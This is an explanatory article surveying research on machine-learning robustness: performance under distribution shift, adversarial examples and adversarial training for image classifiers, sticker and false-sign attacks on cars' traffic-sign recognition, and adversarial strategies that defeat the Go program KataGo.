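In the X-ray test, 1,800 models were trained on four public collections to tell whether an image showed any abnormality, and a fifth collection served as the new domain. Across all the new images, the correlation was strongly positive (0.85). In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article for MIT, Jarvis reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, puts the share at 6% to 75% across the new settings they studied.

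This is a comparison between models, and doesn't mean that the best ones misdiagnose three patients in four. Suppose model A is better than model B in domain, and both then read 1,000 X-rays from a new hospital. On 750 of them, A gets 540 right and B gets 570. On the other 250, A gets 240 right and B gets 170. Model A is better overall, with 780 correct against 740, but it makes 30 more mistakes than B on three quarters of the images.

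The 77% can also include images on which better models did no worse. The correlation was −0.99 for the best subset of 30,000 images, −0.83 for 50,000, −0.46 for 55,000 and about zero for 60,000. A subset can therefore combine many images that make no difference, and even some that favour better models, with a core that favours weaker models and is harder to dismiss than the 77% figure.

### What a subset chosen by its errors can prove

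Because OODSelect uses the models' errors to choose examples, it could in principle find an unfavourable subset by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the subset with one set of models and measuring the correlation in another. For the X-rays, the correlation stayed negative, though its strength changed, even when the two sets had different architectures. Random subsets of a reasonable size kept the positive correlation. The subsets that OODSelect chose at different sizes also shared more images than expected by chance.

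These checks make it unlikely that the result is an accident of particular models, and they show that certain images consistently favour models with lower in-domain accuracy. But the researchers held out only models and did not test the finding on held-out patients, so a hospital could not use it to tell in advance which new patients' images would do the same. The X-ray subset offers some clues, since it differed from the full collection in patients' sex and race. One category of pleural disease, which affects the lining of the lungs, also appeared in 68% of the subset compared with 61% of the full collection, but that is a small difference for a subset that is supposed to reveal a shortcut.

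Wrong labels may also explain part of the result. If software has recorded an abnormal X-ray as normal, a good model will be marked wrong on it more often than a poor one. Salaudeen and colleagues tried to rule out label errors by showing that the images most models get wrong usually gave only a weak correlation. However, images that nearly every model gets wrong are different from images that only the better models seem to get wrong, so label errors remain a possible explanation.

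Errors in the training labels can reverse the usual pattern too. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which they had made the region predict the label. With correct labels, models that did better in-domain also did better out of domain. The relation became negative only after they corrupted many of the labels and let the models memorise the errors, and it stayed positive if training stopped before then. In these experiments a spurious correlation alone did not make the relation negative, so a negative relation does not prove that a shortcut is the whole cause.

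The work by Salaudeen and colleagues only partly answers Nastl and Hardt. It gives good reason to distrust a single average, including Nastl and Hardt's, because using all inputs could raise average accuracy while harming some people. But Salaudeen and colleagues used images and text, while Nastl and Hardt used tables. Salaudeen and colleagues also ranked models by in-domain accuracy instead of comparing causal inputs with others. Their results don't show that a causal predictor would have done better on the difficult subsets. A direct test would name vulnerable groups in the 16 tasks beforehand and, for each group, compare predictors that use only causal inputs with predictors that use all inputs.

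### Benchmarks that disagree

Researchers already commonly test image classifiers on groups named beforehand, but the results depend heavily on the dataset. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) examined published scores for 22 correction methods, each measured by its accuracy on the group where it did worst. Scores on Waterbirds, which places birds against misleading backgrounds, correlated only mildly with scores on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and negatively with scores on NICO++, another image benchmark. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++.

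Bell and colleagues propose that a valid benchmark should pass three tests. Ordinary training should do noticeably worse on some groups than on others, different correction methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should rank methods in much the same way as other benchmarks with a similar problem. To judge similarity, they train one model normally and another with extra weight on small groups, then calculate how much better the reweighted model predicts the worst group:

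$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{ordinary model})}$$

K was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++. Reweighting did not help on NICO++, which suggests that spurious correlation is not the main difficulty there. This would help explain why the benchmarks disagree, since they would be measuring different things. The ImageNetBG dataset failed all three tests. Bell and colleagues advise developers to calculate K for their own data and choose the method that does best on the benchmark with the closest value, although this requires labels for the suspected shortcut.

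Such labels are often missing, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* emphasises. The study compared correction methods on small image datasets with very strong spurious correlations. Methods that build on explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than Group DRO and another standard method. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which alters training images slightly so that the model's answer flips, then adds the altered images to the training data. Sidney Bender, one of the study's two researchers, had helped develop that method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. The study also applied Group DRO only to repair a model that was already biased, although it is usually applied from the start of training.

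The study's practical warnings apply whichever method performed best. Software that groups images by their heatmaps had trouble finding very small groups. Tuning was also unreliable because the validation data contained so few of the unusual cases. If 2 of 200 validation images show a cow away from grass, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is too coarse for choosing between methods.

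### Matching the method to the change

The evidence supports different methods for different changes.

| Expected change | Best-supported approach |
|---|---|
| The same kinds of cases in different proportions | Ordinary training on all useful inputs |
| A moderate change in unmeasured causes | All useful inputs, including effects of the outcome |
| A large change in how one known effect arises or is recorded | Remove that input and anything that depends on it |
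| More cases from a known group that is rare in the training data | Reweighting or Group DRO, if there are enough labelled cases to tune it |
| Someone acts on an input in order to change the outcome | A causal model or an experiment |

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which removing every effect would discard useful information. A model predicts skin cancer from its causes and symptoms, and the new patients have a different range of skin tones, which changes how some symptoms appear. If another symptom is unaffected, adding it to the causes gives a predictor that still holds for the new patients and can be more accurate than one using the causes alone. If there are no hidden common causes, the general rule is to leave out the outcome's effects whose own mechanisms change, along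 with everything those effects influence, and to keep all other inputs.

Developers usually don't know exactly which inputs will change. They can instead train several candidate predictors on the old data, each with a different set of inputs, and choose between them using a few labelled cases from the new setting. For linear models, Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed is roughly inversely proportional to the difference in error between the best candidate and its rivals. Large shifts tend to produce large differences, so a small sample may be enough when a wrong choice would do the most harm. After a small shift, no algorithm can choose reliably from a small sample, but a wrong choice then adds little error.

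## Image classifiers and small deliberate changes to the input

A small shift in the data usually adds little error, but a small change chosen to cause an error can add a lot. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) demonstrated this with AlexNet, then a leading image classifier. The researchers took photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and used software to search for a slight change to each that would produce a label they chose. The altered photographs looked the same to a person, but AlexNet classified all those shown in the paper's illustration as ostriches. The average change was about 0.65% of the brightness range. The researchers called such inputs adversarial examples.

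Random changes of the same size are mostly harmless. In one network trained on handwritten digits, deliberately chosen changes with an average size of 0.058, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), made every answer wrong. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in the same network. With so much random noise that people could hardly read the digits, about half the answers were still correct.

Images altered to fool one network also fooled others, though less often. Some of these other networks had a different design, and some were trained on entirely separate images, so adversarial examples are not just accidents of one network's training.

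### Why many tiny changes add up

The first widely accepted explanation came from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It starts with a linear model, which multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most ε. A change of ηᵢ adds wᵢηᵢ to the score, which is largest when ηᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as the weight. The highest score the attacker can reach is therefore

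$$\max_{|\eta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_i w_i(x_i+\eta_i) \;=\; \sum_i w_i x_i \;+\; \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the score rises by εmn. The total effect can therefore grow with n even though the limit ε on each input stays the same.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Let the average absolute weight be 0.01 and let ε be 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The attacker can raise the score by 0.01 × 150,528 / 255, or about 5.9. If the picture starts with a score of −3, meaning a 5% probability that it shows a cat, its new score of 2.9 means a 95% probability. Changing each input by the same amount, up or down at random, would typically move the score by only about 0.015, because most of the effects cancel.

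With the same average weight, the attacker would gain only 0.03 on a 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image of a digit. In practice a model with more inputs may have smaller weights, so larger pictures are not always easier to attack.

Designers build neural networks largely from linear parts, which are easier to train, although the networks as a whole are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore estimated how each pixel affected a network's loss and moved every pixel a fixed amount in the direction that increased it. After this single step, one digit classifier misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, which people could still read easily.

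The success of such a simple method supports the linear account. But many networks consist of a large number of linear pieces joined together, and the account assumes that an image and its altered version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie on different pieces, and that a network bends more in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. The formula is exact for linear models but at best an approximation for deep networks. It also doesn't explain why a network gives weight to patterns that people can't see.

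### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that these patterns are real and help the network classify ordinary images. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as dogs and ships, and on a reduced version of the much larger ImageNet.

The researchers took each training picture, say of a dog, and altered it slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as something else, say a ship. They then labelled the picture "ship". To a person, the altered pictures had the wrong labels. The researchers trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal ones with correct labels.

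In one version, they chose the new class at random, so what a person could see in the picture was almost unrelated to its label. In the other, the new class followed a fixed rule. For instance, every dog was labeled a frog and every frog a horse. A network that learned the visible shapes from this second set would label every real dog a frog and score zero on the test.

| Training pictures | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
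|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%, so the new networks must have learned something from the imperceptible changes that also helps to classify normal pictures. This is good evidence that ordinary networks rely partly on patterns that are real but fragile.

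Ilyas and colleagues define these terms for a task with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1 and a feature f gives a number for each picture x. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the most harmful allowed change δ:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

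A fragile feature predicts the label on ordinary images but stops predicting it after a small deliberate change to the input. Training to minimise average error selects features only for how well they predict on the training images, so it does not favour an animal's ears over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well. More pictures of the same kind would not help, just as more pictures of cows on grass would not stop a classifier from relying on the grass.

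The theory also explains why one altered picture can fool many networks, since networks trained on similar data will learn many of the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the pictures relabelled by a fixed rule. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by attacks made on the original network.

### Objections to the theory

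Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Gabriel Goh found a small amount of leakage of visible cues into the relabelled pictures in the version with random labels. Such leakage can't explain the score in the other version, where visible cues would have lowered it.

A more serious objection is that fragile patterns do not account for every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed altered pictures that fooled one network but not others, and a new network trained on them could not learn to classify normal pictures. Ilyas and colleagues accept this result and claim only that fragile patterns are one cause of adversarial examples.

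In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) successfully repeated the main experiment and then tried to separate the two kinds. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. If an altered picture also changed the copies' combined output, it probably used a pattern in the data. Otherwise, it had exploited a quirk of one network, which they call an adversarial bug. Many of the smallest successful changes were bugs, while larger ones mostly used patterns in the data.

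Bugs, the adversarial examples designed not to fool other networks, were also easy to disrupt. When Crawford and colleagues applied slight random rotations, crops and colour changes to the altered pictures, ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95% of the time. Bugs kept theirs only 4% of the time, and 86% went back to the correct label.

Researchers also disagree about what the fragile patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and not strange artefacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the patterns are generally useful, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good all-purpose representations of images from them alone. This objection narrows the sense in which the patterns are "real", but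 they still predict labels on new pictures from the same source.

### Adversarial training and its cost

The main defence is to train the classifier on altered pictures. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their digit classifier, its error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86% to 90%.

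Adversarial training, as researchers now call it, solves two problems, one inside the other:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner part searches for the allowed change δ that gives the highest loss on a picture, and the outer part adjusts the network's numbers θ to reduce that loss. This method resembles Group DRO, except that it protects against the worst version of each picture instead of the worst group of pictures. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses a classic theorem to justify alternating between the two parts. If the software has found the worst change, adjusting the network to do better on that altered picture also reduces the worst-case loss. In practice the software only approximates the worst change, often in ten small steps. *Adversarial Robustness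 Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the computation for such training at nine times that of ordinary training.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on normal pictures because it discourages the network from using useful but fragile patterns. Suppose fur texture distinguishes cats from dogs 99% of the time and outline 90% of the time, and that small changes can reverse the texture but not the outline. A network that uses texture scores 99% on normal pictures and 0% under attack, while one that uses outline scores 90% in both cases. The trade-off is not inevitable in every task, since Ilyas and colleagues describe artificial data on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

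*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured how much accuracy was lost for robustness in 186 models listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers. The leaderboard applies the same four attacks to each model, because many proposed defences had only appeared to work. The table shows the most robust model for each dataset and, for comparison, the best accuracy of any ordinary model.

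| Dataset | Largest change per input | Best ordinary model, normal pictures | Most robust model, normal pictures | Most robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

Part of the gap in accuracy on normal pictures arises because the best ordinary models have different designs from the robust ones. Bunzel compared all 30 robust models on ImageNet with ordinary networks of the same or a very similar design, and the robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate. The ordinary networks were trained with older recipes, so the true difference may be larger.

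The records in the table date from 2024, and Bunzel found no newer models on the leaderboard in July 2026. Progress has continued slowly elsewhere. The training method in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) improved on the best comparable method and reached 72.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 56.4% on ImageNet, both below the records. For models that connect images with text, *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports a gain of about 20% over the previous best robustness on ImageNet, after adversarial training from scratch on web data.

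Larger models and more data are unlikely to close the gap with current methods. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million artificial pictures and fitted a formula to the results. It predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024.

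### Stickers on traffic signs

The leaderboard's attacks make tiny changes to a digital file. An attacker on the street would more likely put a sticker on a traffic sign, which makes a large change to a small area, or put up a false sign. Such attacks have often worked in tests on academic models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs also consistently fooled one commercial system on the road.

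In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test on four car models from popular brands, all from 2023 or 2024. They reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the software. They assumed the attacker had no access to the car's software, so they designed the stickers on publicly available vision models and hoped the stickers would also work on the cars. They drove each car past stop signs or 25 mph signs at 5 mph, three times for each combination of car, sign and sticker.

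The car recognised the sign every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and missed it every time in the other two. The stickers' overall success rate was therefore 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original studies' tests on models the stickers were not designed for.

One likely reason is that some cars keep a sign in memory until they pass it. When a sign was shown to four cars for one to three seconds and then hidden for up to a minute, three of them still responded as if it were there when they drove past the spot. A sticker therefore has to hide a real sign from these cars' software throughout the approach, while a false sign has to be detected only once.

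Suppose the software remembers any sign it detects and makes ten independent checks as the car approaches. A sticker that hides a sign 90% of the time at each check has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of hiding it for all ten. A false sign that works only 10% of the time at each check has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, chance of being accepted at least once. Academic studies usually averaged success over many camera frames, which overstates the risk of hidden signs and understates the risk of false ones. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to account for memory, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

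Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every sticker and the car that missed stop signs had it. The commercial software may have learned different patterns than the public models did. The car that failed was also more vulnerable than expected from the academic results. One of the two successful attacks had worked less than 20% of the time on other models in its original study, but it worked in all three runs on this car. An average over products is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to any one of them.

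A later test fits the prediction that false signs are more dangerous. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that commercial systems accepted false speed-limit and children-crossing signs in 97% of runs. The test covered only a few vehicles on a sunny afternoon. Both studies judged success by what the car displayed, so they do not establish how often a car would brake or speed up in response.

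### Classifiers that ask how the image could have arisen

Most image classifiers go straight from the picture to the label. A generative classifier works in the opposite direction, an approach also known as analysis by synthesis. For each label y, it estimates how likely that kind of object would be to produce the picture x, then combines this with how common the label is:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y}\ p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

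Recent versions use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and are the basis of many image generators. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the software adds noise to the picture, then removes it once for each label, as if the picture showed a cat, then a dog and so on. It chooses the label whose reconstruction is closest to the original.

A generative classifier may be less prone to shortcuts because it has to account for the whole picture. Grass may be enough to label most cows correctly, but a generator needs more than grass to draw one. The background still affects the result. Suppose that for a cow on a beach, the animal's shape favours "cow" by 20 points on a logarithmic scale and the sand favours "camel" by 6. The classifier correctly chooses "cow". If the sand filled most of the picture and favoured "camel" by 25, it would choose "camel".

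The results so far are promising. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), generative classifiers did better than ordinary ones both on data like the training data and on realistic distribution shifts. Huang and colleagues cite other studies in which diffusion classifiers resisted adversarial examples and made mistakes similar to people's.

The main limitation of generative classifiers is the amount of computation they need, which *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* calls "impractically high". On ImageNet, the software would have to reconstruct each picture for each of 1,000 labels, so researchers have rarely tested the method on the full dataset. The robustness of these classifiers is also harder to verify. RobustBench excludes defences that rely on randomness or repeated optimisation when classifying a picture, because such defences have often failed against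 attacks designed specifically for them. Huang and colleagues tested a related method that classifies pictures from a diffusion model's internal features, and found that its accuracy under attack dropped substantially once the attack took the method's randomness into account.

Huang and colleagues instead used a diffusion model only during training. They trained an ordinary classifier adversarially while encouraging its internal features to match those of the diffusion model. Adding this to the best existing method raised accuracy under attack by about 0.5 to 2 percentage points and required no extra computation after training. They also tried matching the features of a similar network that had learned to classify noisy pictures but not to generate them. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was then 62.6%, compared with 64.1% with the diffusion model and 63.4% with neither. The improvement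 therefore seems to depend on the diffusion model having learned to generate pictures.

These classifiers are still only partly explanatory. They represent how a label gives rise to a picture, but their generator is a statistical model fitted to photographs, with no explicit account of light, anatomy or cameras.

### Effects on human viewers

Adversarial examples can also mislead people, though much less than they mislead ordinary networks. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Elsayed and colleagues in which pictures altered to fool ordinary networks also fooled people, but only when they had very little time to look. In later work by Gaziv and colleagues, changes designed to fool robust networks were more effective on people. Extra viewing time did not always help with these pictures.

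Bartoldson and colleagues ran a small test using CIFAR-10 pictures that fooled their best network. They estimate that people would correctly classify about 90% of all attacked test pictures, compared with 74% for the network. The other 10% no longer clearly showed what their labels said, such as a picture labelled "horse" that didn't look like one after the attack. A score of 100% under these attacks is therefore not a sensible target, and the most robust models are closer to human performance than they appear on the leaderboard.

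This overlap is some evidence that robust networks use more of the cues people use. But *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study of robust ImageNet classifiers, found that a classifier can resist these attacks and still sort pictures differently from people.

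## Superhuman Go programs that lose to a weak opponent

A program that plays the board game Go can calculate exactly how any sequence of moves would change the board, whereas an image classifier has no exact rules for checking its answers. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat one of the strongest Go programs in almost every game, even though a beginner could beat that opponent (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

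In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. As *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) explains, stones of the same colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to it are its liberties. A stone in the middle of an empty board has four liberties, and two connected stones have six. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

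### How KataGo chooses a move

The program was KataGo, created by David Wu and at the time the strongest that anyone could download. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The network learned to do both from tens of millions of games that KataGo played against itself.

KataGo combines the network with a search that follows the exact rules. The search builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time. Wherever it is KataGo's turn in the tree, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

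$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N_c}$$

V̄(c) is the average estimate for the positions examined so far after move c, and π(c) is the network's probability for that move. N is the number of positions examined after the current one, N_c is the number of those reached through c, and α sets how much the search explores. On the opponent's turn, the search uses the same method to look for the move that is worst for KataGo.

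Suppose α is 1 and the search has examined 100 positions. Move A has an average of 0.6, a probability of 0.5 and 60 examined positions, so it scores 0.6 + 0.5 × 10/61, or about 0.68. Move B has an average of 0.5, a probability of 0.3 and 9 examined positions, so it scores 0.5 + 0.3 × 10/10 = 0.8. The search therefore examines B next. When the search ends, KataGo usually plays the move it has examined most.

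Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without search plays like a weak professional, and that beyond about 128 visits it plays better than any human. In July 2026 the South Korean champion Shin Jin-seo won a three-game series against KataGo, a first according to PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. But Shin started with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and had five hours per game while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报.

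### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained their opponent in much the same way as KataGo, except that it played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position, but their method did not inspect its weights. They trained the opponent first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones, and then gradually increased how much KataGo searched.

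The first opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game. After the researchers added a rule against such passes, that opponent lost every game. They then trained a second opponent against the patched program, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it played a different strategy. The table shows the second opponent's results against KataGo without the patch.

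| KataGo's visits per move | Opponent's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on a powerful home computer.

The second opponent first places a small group of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. The opponent then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. In one game this took more than 100 moves, and KataGo could have saved its stones with moves that a person who had played for a few months might have found. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of a game, then collapsed, often just one move before the capture.

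The opponent is poor at ordinary Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS Go server, where it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

People can use the same strategy without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the weak opponent's games and then won 14 of 15 against the strongest program available on KGS. Pelrine also won after giving that program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. The strategy also worked against several other leading programs, so it does not depend on a flaw specific to one network.

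### Why the network misjudges rings

Wu hypothesizes that the network adds up a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone, and cannot detect when the information has gone all the way round a ring. Suppose each stone adds its own liberties to the total from the stone on its left and passes the result to the right. In a straight line, the last stone gets the correct total, but a ring has no last stone, so the same liberties are counted again on each lap. A ring with four liberties would have a total of 8 after two laps and 12 after three. The network would then evaluate the group as very safe when it was close to capture.

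There is good evidence that the ring shape itself causes the error. Wang and colleagues broke the ring in board positions by changing one or two stones, without changing any group's prospects or the best next moves, and KataGo's evaluation changed greatly. Inside the network, the change showed up most clearly in a few components of one layer, and later training on ring positions altered the same components. When the ring was already broken, moving a stone had no such effect.

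KataGo's ordinary code counts liberties and gives the network the counts as inputs, so the mistake probably lies in how the network uses them. The evidence does not establish that the network counts liberties twice.

A person can count liberties by following the edge of a group and counting each empty point once, which works for any shape, even an unfamiliar one. In these games a person would also notice that the small group inside the ring has few liberties and capture it first. Tseng, McLean and colleagues estimate in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that an amateur could defend correctly practically every time. But counting liberties is only a small part of Go, and someone who relied on it alone would lose an ordinary game to KataGo.

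Developers can sometimes add a general rule to a network. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and the result depends on the stones in its path, which may be on the far side. Beginners learn to read ladders early, but Go networks handle them poorly. KataGo's code works out ladders with an explicit procedure and passes the result to the network, which solved the problem. Developers can do this only for weaknesses they know about and can write a procedure for.

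The programs probably lose partly because their training games contain few rings. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer writes that self-play covers ordinary fights between groups fairly well but rarely produces rings, and that what the network learns from ordinary fights does not carry over well enough to rings. This resembles the cow on the beach, except that a Go opponent can create the rare case in almost every game.

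### Why more search helps only partly

The rules of Go determine who would win from any position if both sides played perfectly, but the game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so no program can work out the winner of a typical position from the rules alone. KataGo's search stops long before the end of most games and uses the network's estimates. If the network rates a ring as safe when it can be captured, every continuation that stops before the capture looks good for KataGo. The network also influences which moves the search examines, so the search may barely explore the move that would save the ring.

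KataGo had a perfect model of the rules, and its weakness was in this learned judgement. More search reduces the problem because more continuations reach the capture, where the rules remove the stones and the loss is obvious. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo more search in ten positions where it had made a losing move at 1,600 visits.

| Visits | Positions with a winning move ranked first |
|---|---|
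| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

These positions came from games against an earlier version of the opponent, which had trained against play that used little search. The final version set its traps further ahead. In its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, the last chance to save the ring came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 moves in the earlier version's wins. If each turn offered ten plausible moves, looking two moves further ahead would multiply the number of sequences to check by a hundred. The search skips most sequences, so the number it checks grows more slowly than that, but an opponent can still undo much of the benefit of extra search by setting traps further ahead.

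The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits and gave it a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five. Because they had picked positions where KataGo had already failed, the test does not show how often a billion visits would be enough, but it does indicate that search alone is an impractical remedy.

### Three defences and new attacks

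Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, each time training new opponents against the defended program. The first was adversarial training by KataGo's developers. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its self-play games, and later a few tenths of a per cent, from hand-picked ring positions. The original opponent won none of 400 games against a May 2023 version that used search, but after further training it won 47% at 4,096 visits. Its win rate against the original KataGo fell from 97% to 56%, so it had adapted to a different weakness and not simply become a better player.

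The second defence went through nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo to beat the latest opponent and then trained the opponent to beat the new KataGo. For the third defence, they tested whether the convolutional design caused the vulnerability by replacing the convolutional network with a transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly.

| Defence | New opponent's method | Visits per move by the defended program | New opponent's win rate |
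|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, to December 2023 | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-picked positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-picked positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-picked positions, to May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| Hand-picked positions, to May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, ninth-round opponent | 4,096 | 59% |
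| Nine rounds | Ring, ninth-round opponent | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained opponent | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained opponent won only 4% of its games when the defended program had 4,096 visits. But the nine rounds seem to have weakened the program's ordinary play somewhat, since it lost 66% of its games to the version of KataGo it had started from. The rings in the new attacks differed in size, position and the stones inside them, which would hardly matter to a person defending against them.

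In the gift attack, KataGo lets the opponent capture two stones, apparently expecting to take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and KataGo loses far more than the two stones. The search applies this rule, and the network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. But KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions in these positions didn't change with the version of the rule in force. The trap is only two or three moves deep, so more search fixes it more easily than it fixes the ring attack.

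The transformer's defeat is good evidence that convolution is not the only cause of the weakness, but it was a less demanding test than the others. The transformer had far less training than KataGo and needed tens of thousands of visits to play at the level of top humans. The opponent that beat it had used more than four times as much training computation.

Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as a likely cause, because a program that meets only copies of itself is unlikely to explore unusual positions. They also found that, over the nine rounds, training the opponents took 18 times as much computation as training the defence. If attacks took less computation to find, a program could train against many more of them.

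### Progress since 2024

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games from the original ring attack, this reduced the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70% for a purely convolutional network to 24%. The test used existing games, and the results of Tseng and colleagues show that resisting a known attack is weak evidence of resisting a new one. Both networks had learned from a million human games, in which rings are also rare, so self-play is probably not the only way to acquire the weakness.

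According to KataGo's update log, the program began moving to transformers in July 2026, and these are stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks. The log lists no tests against ring attacks, and greater strength in ordinary games is weak evidence of resistance to them.

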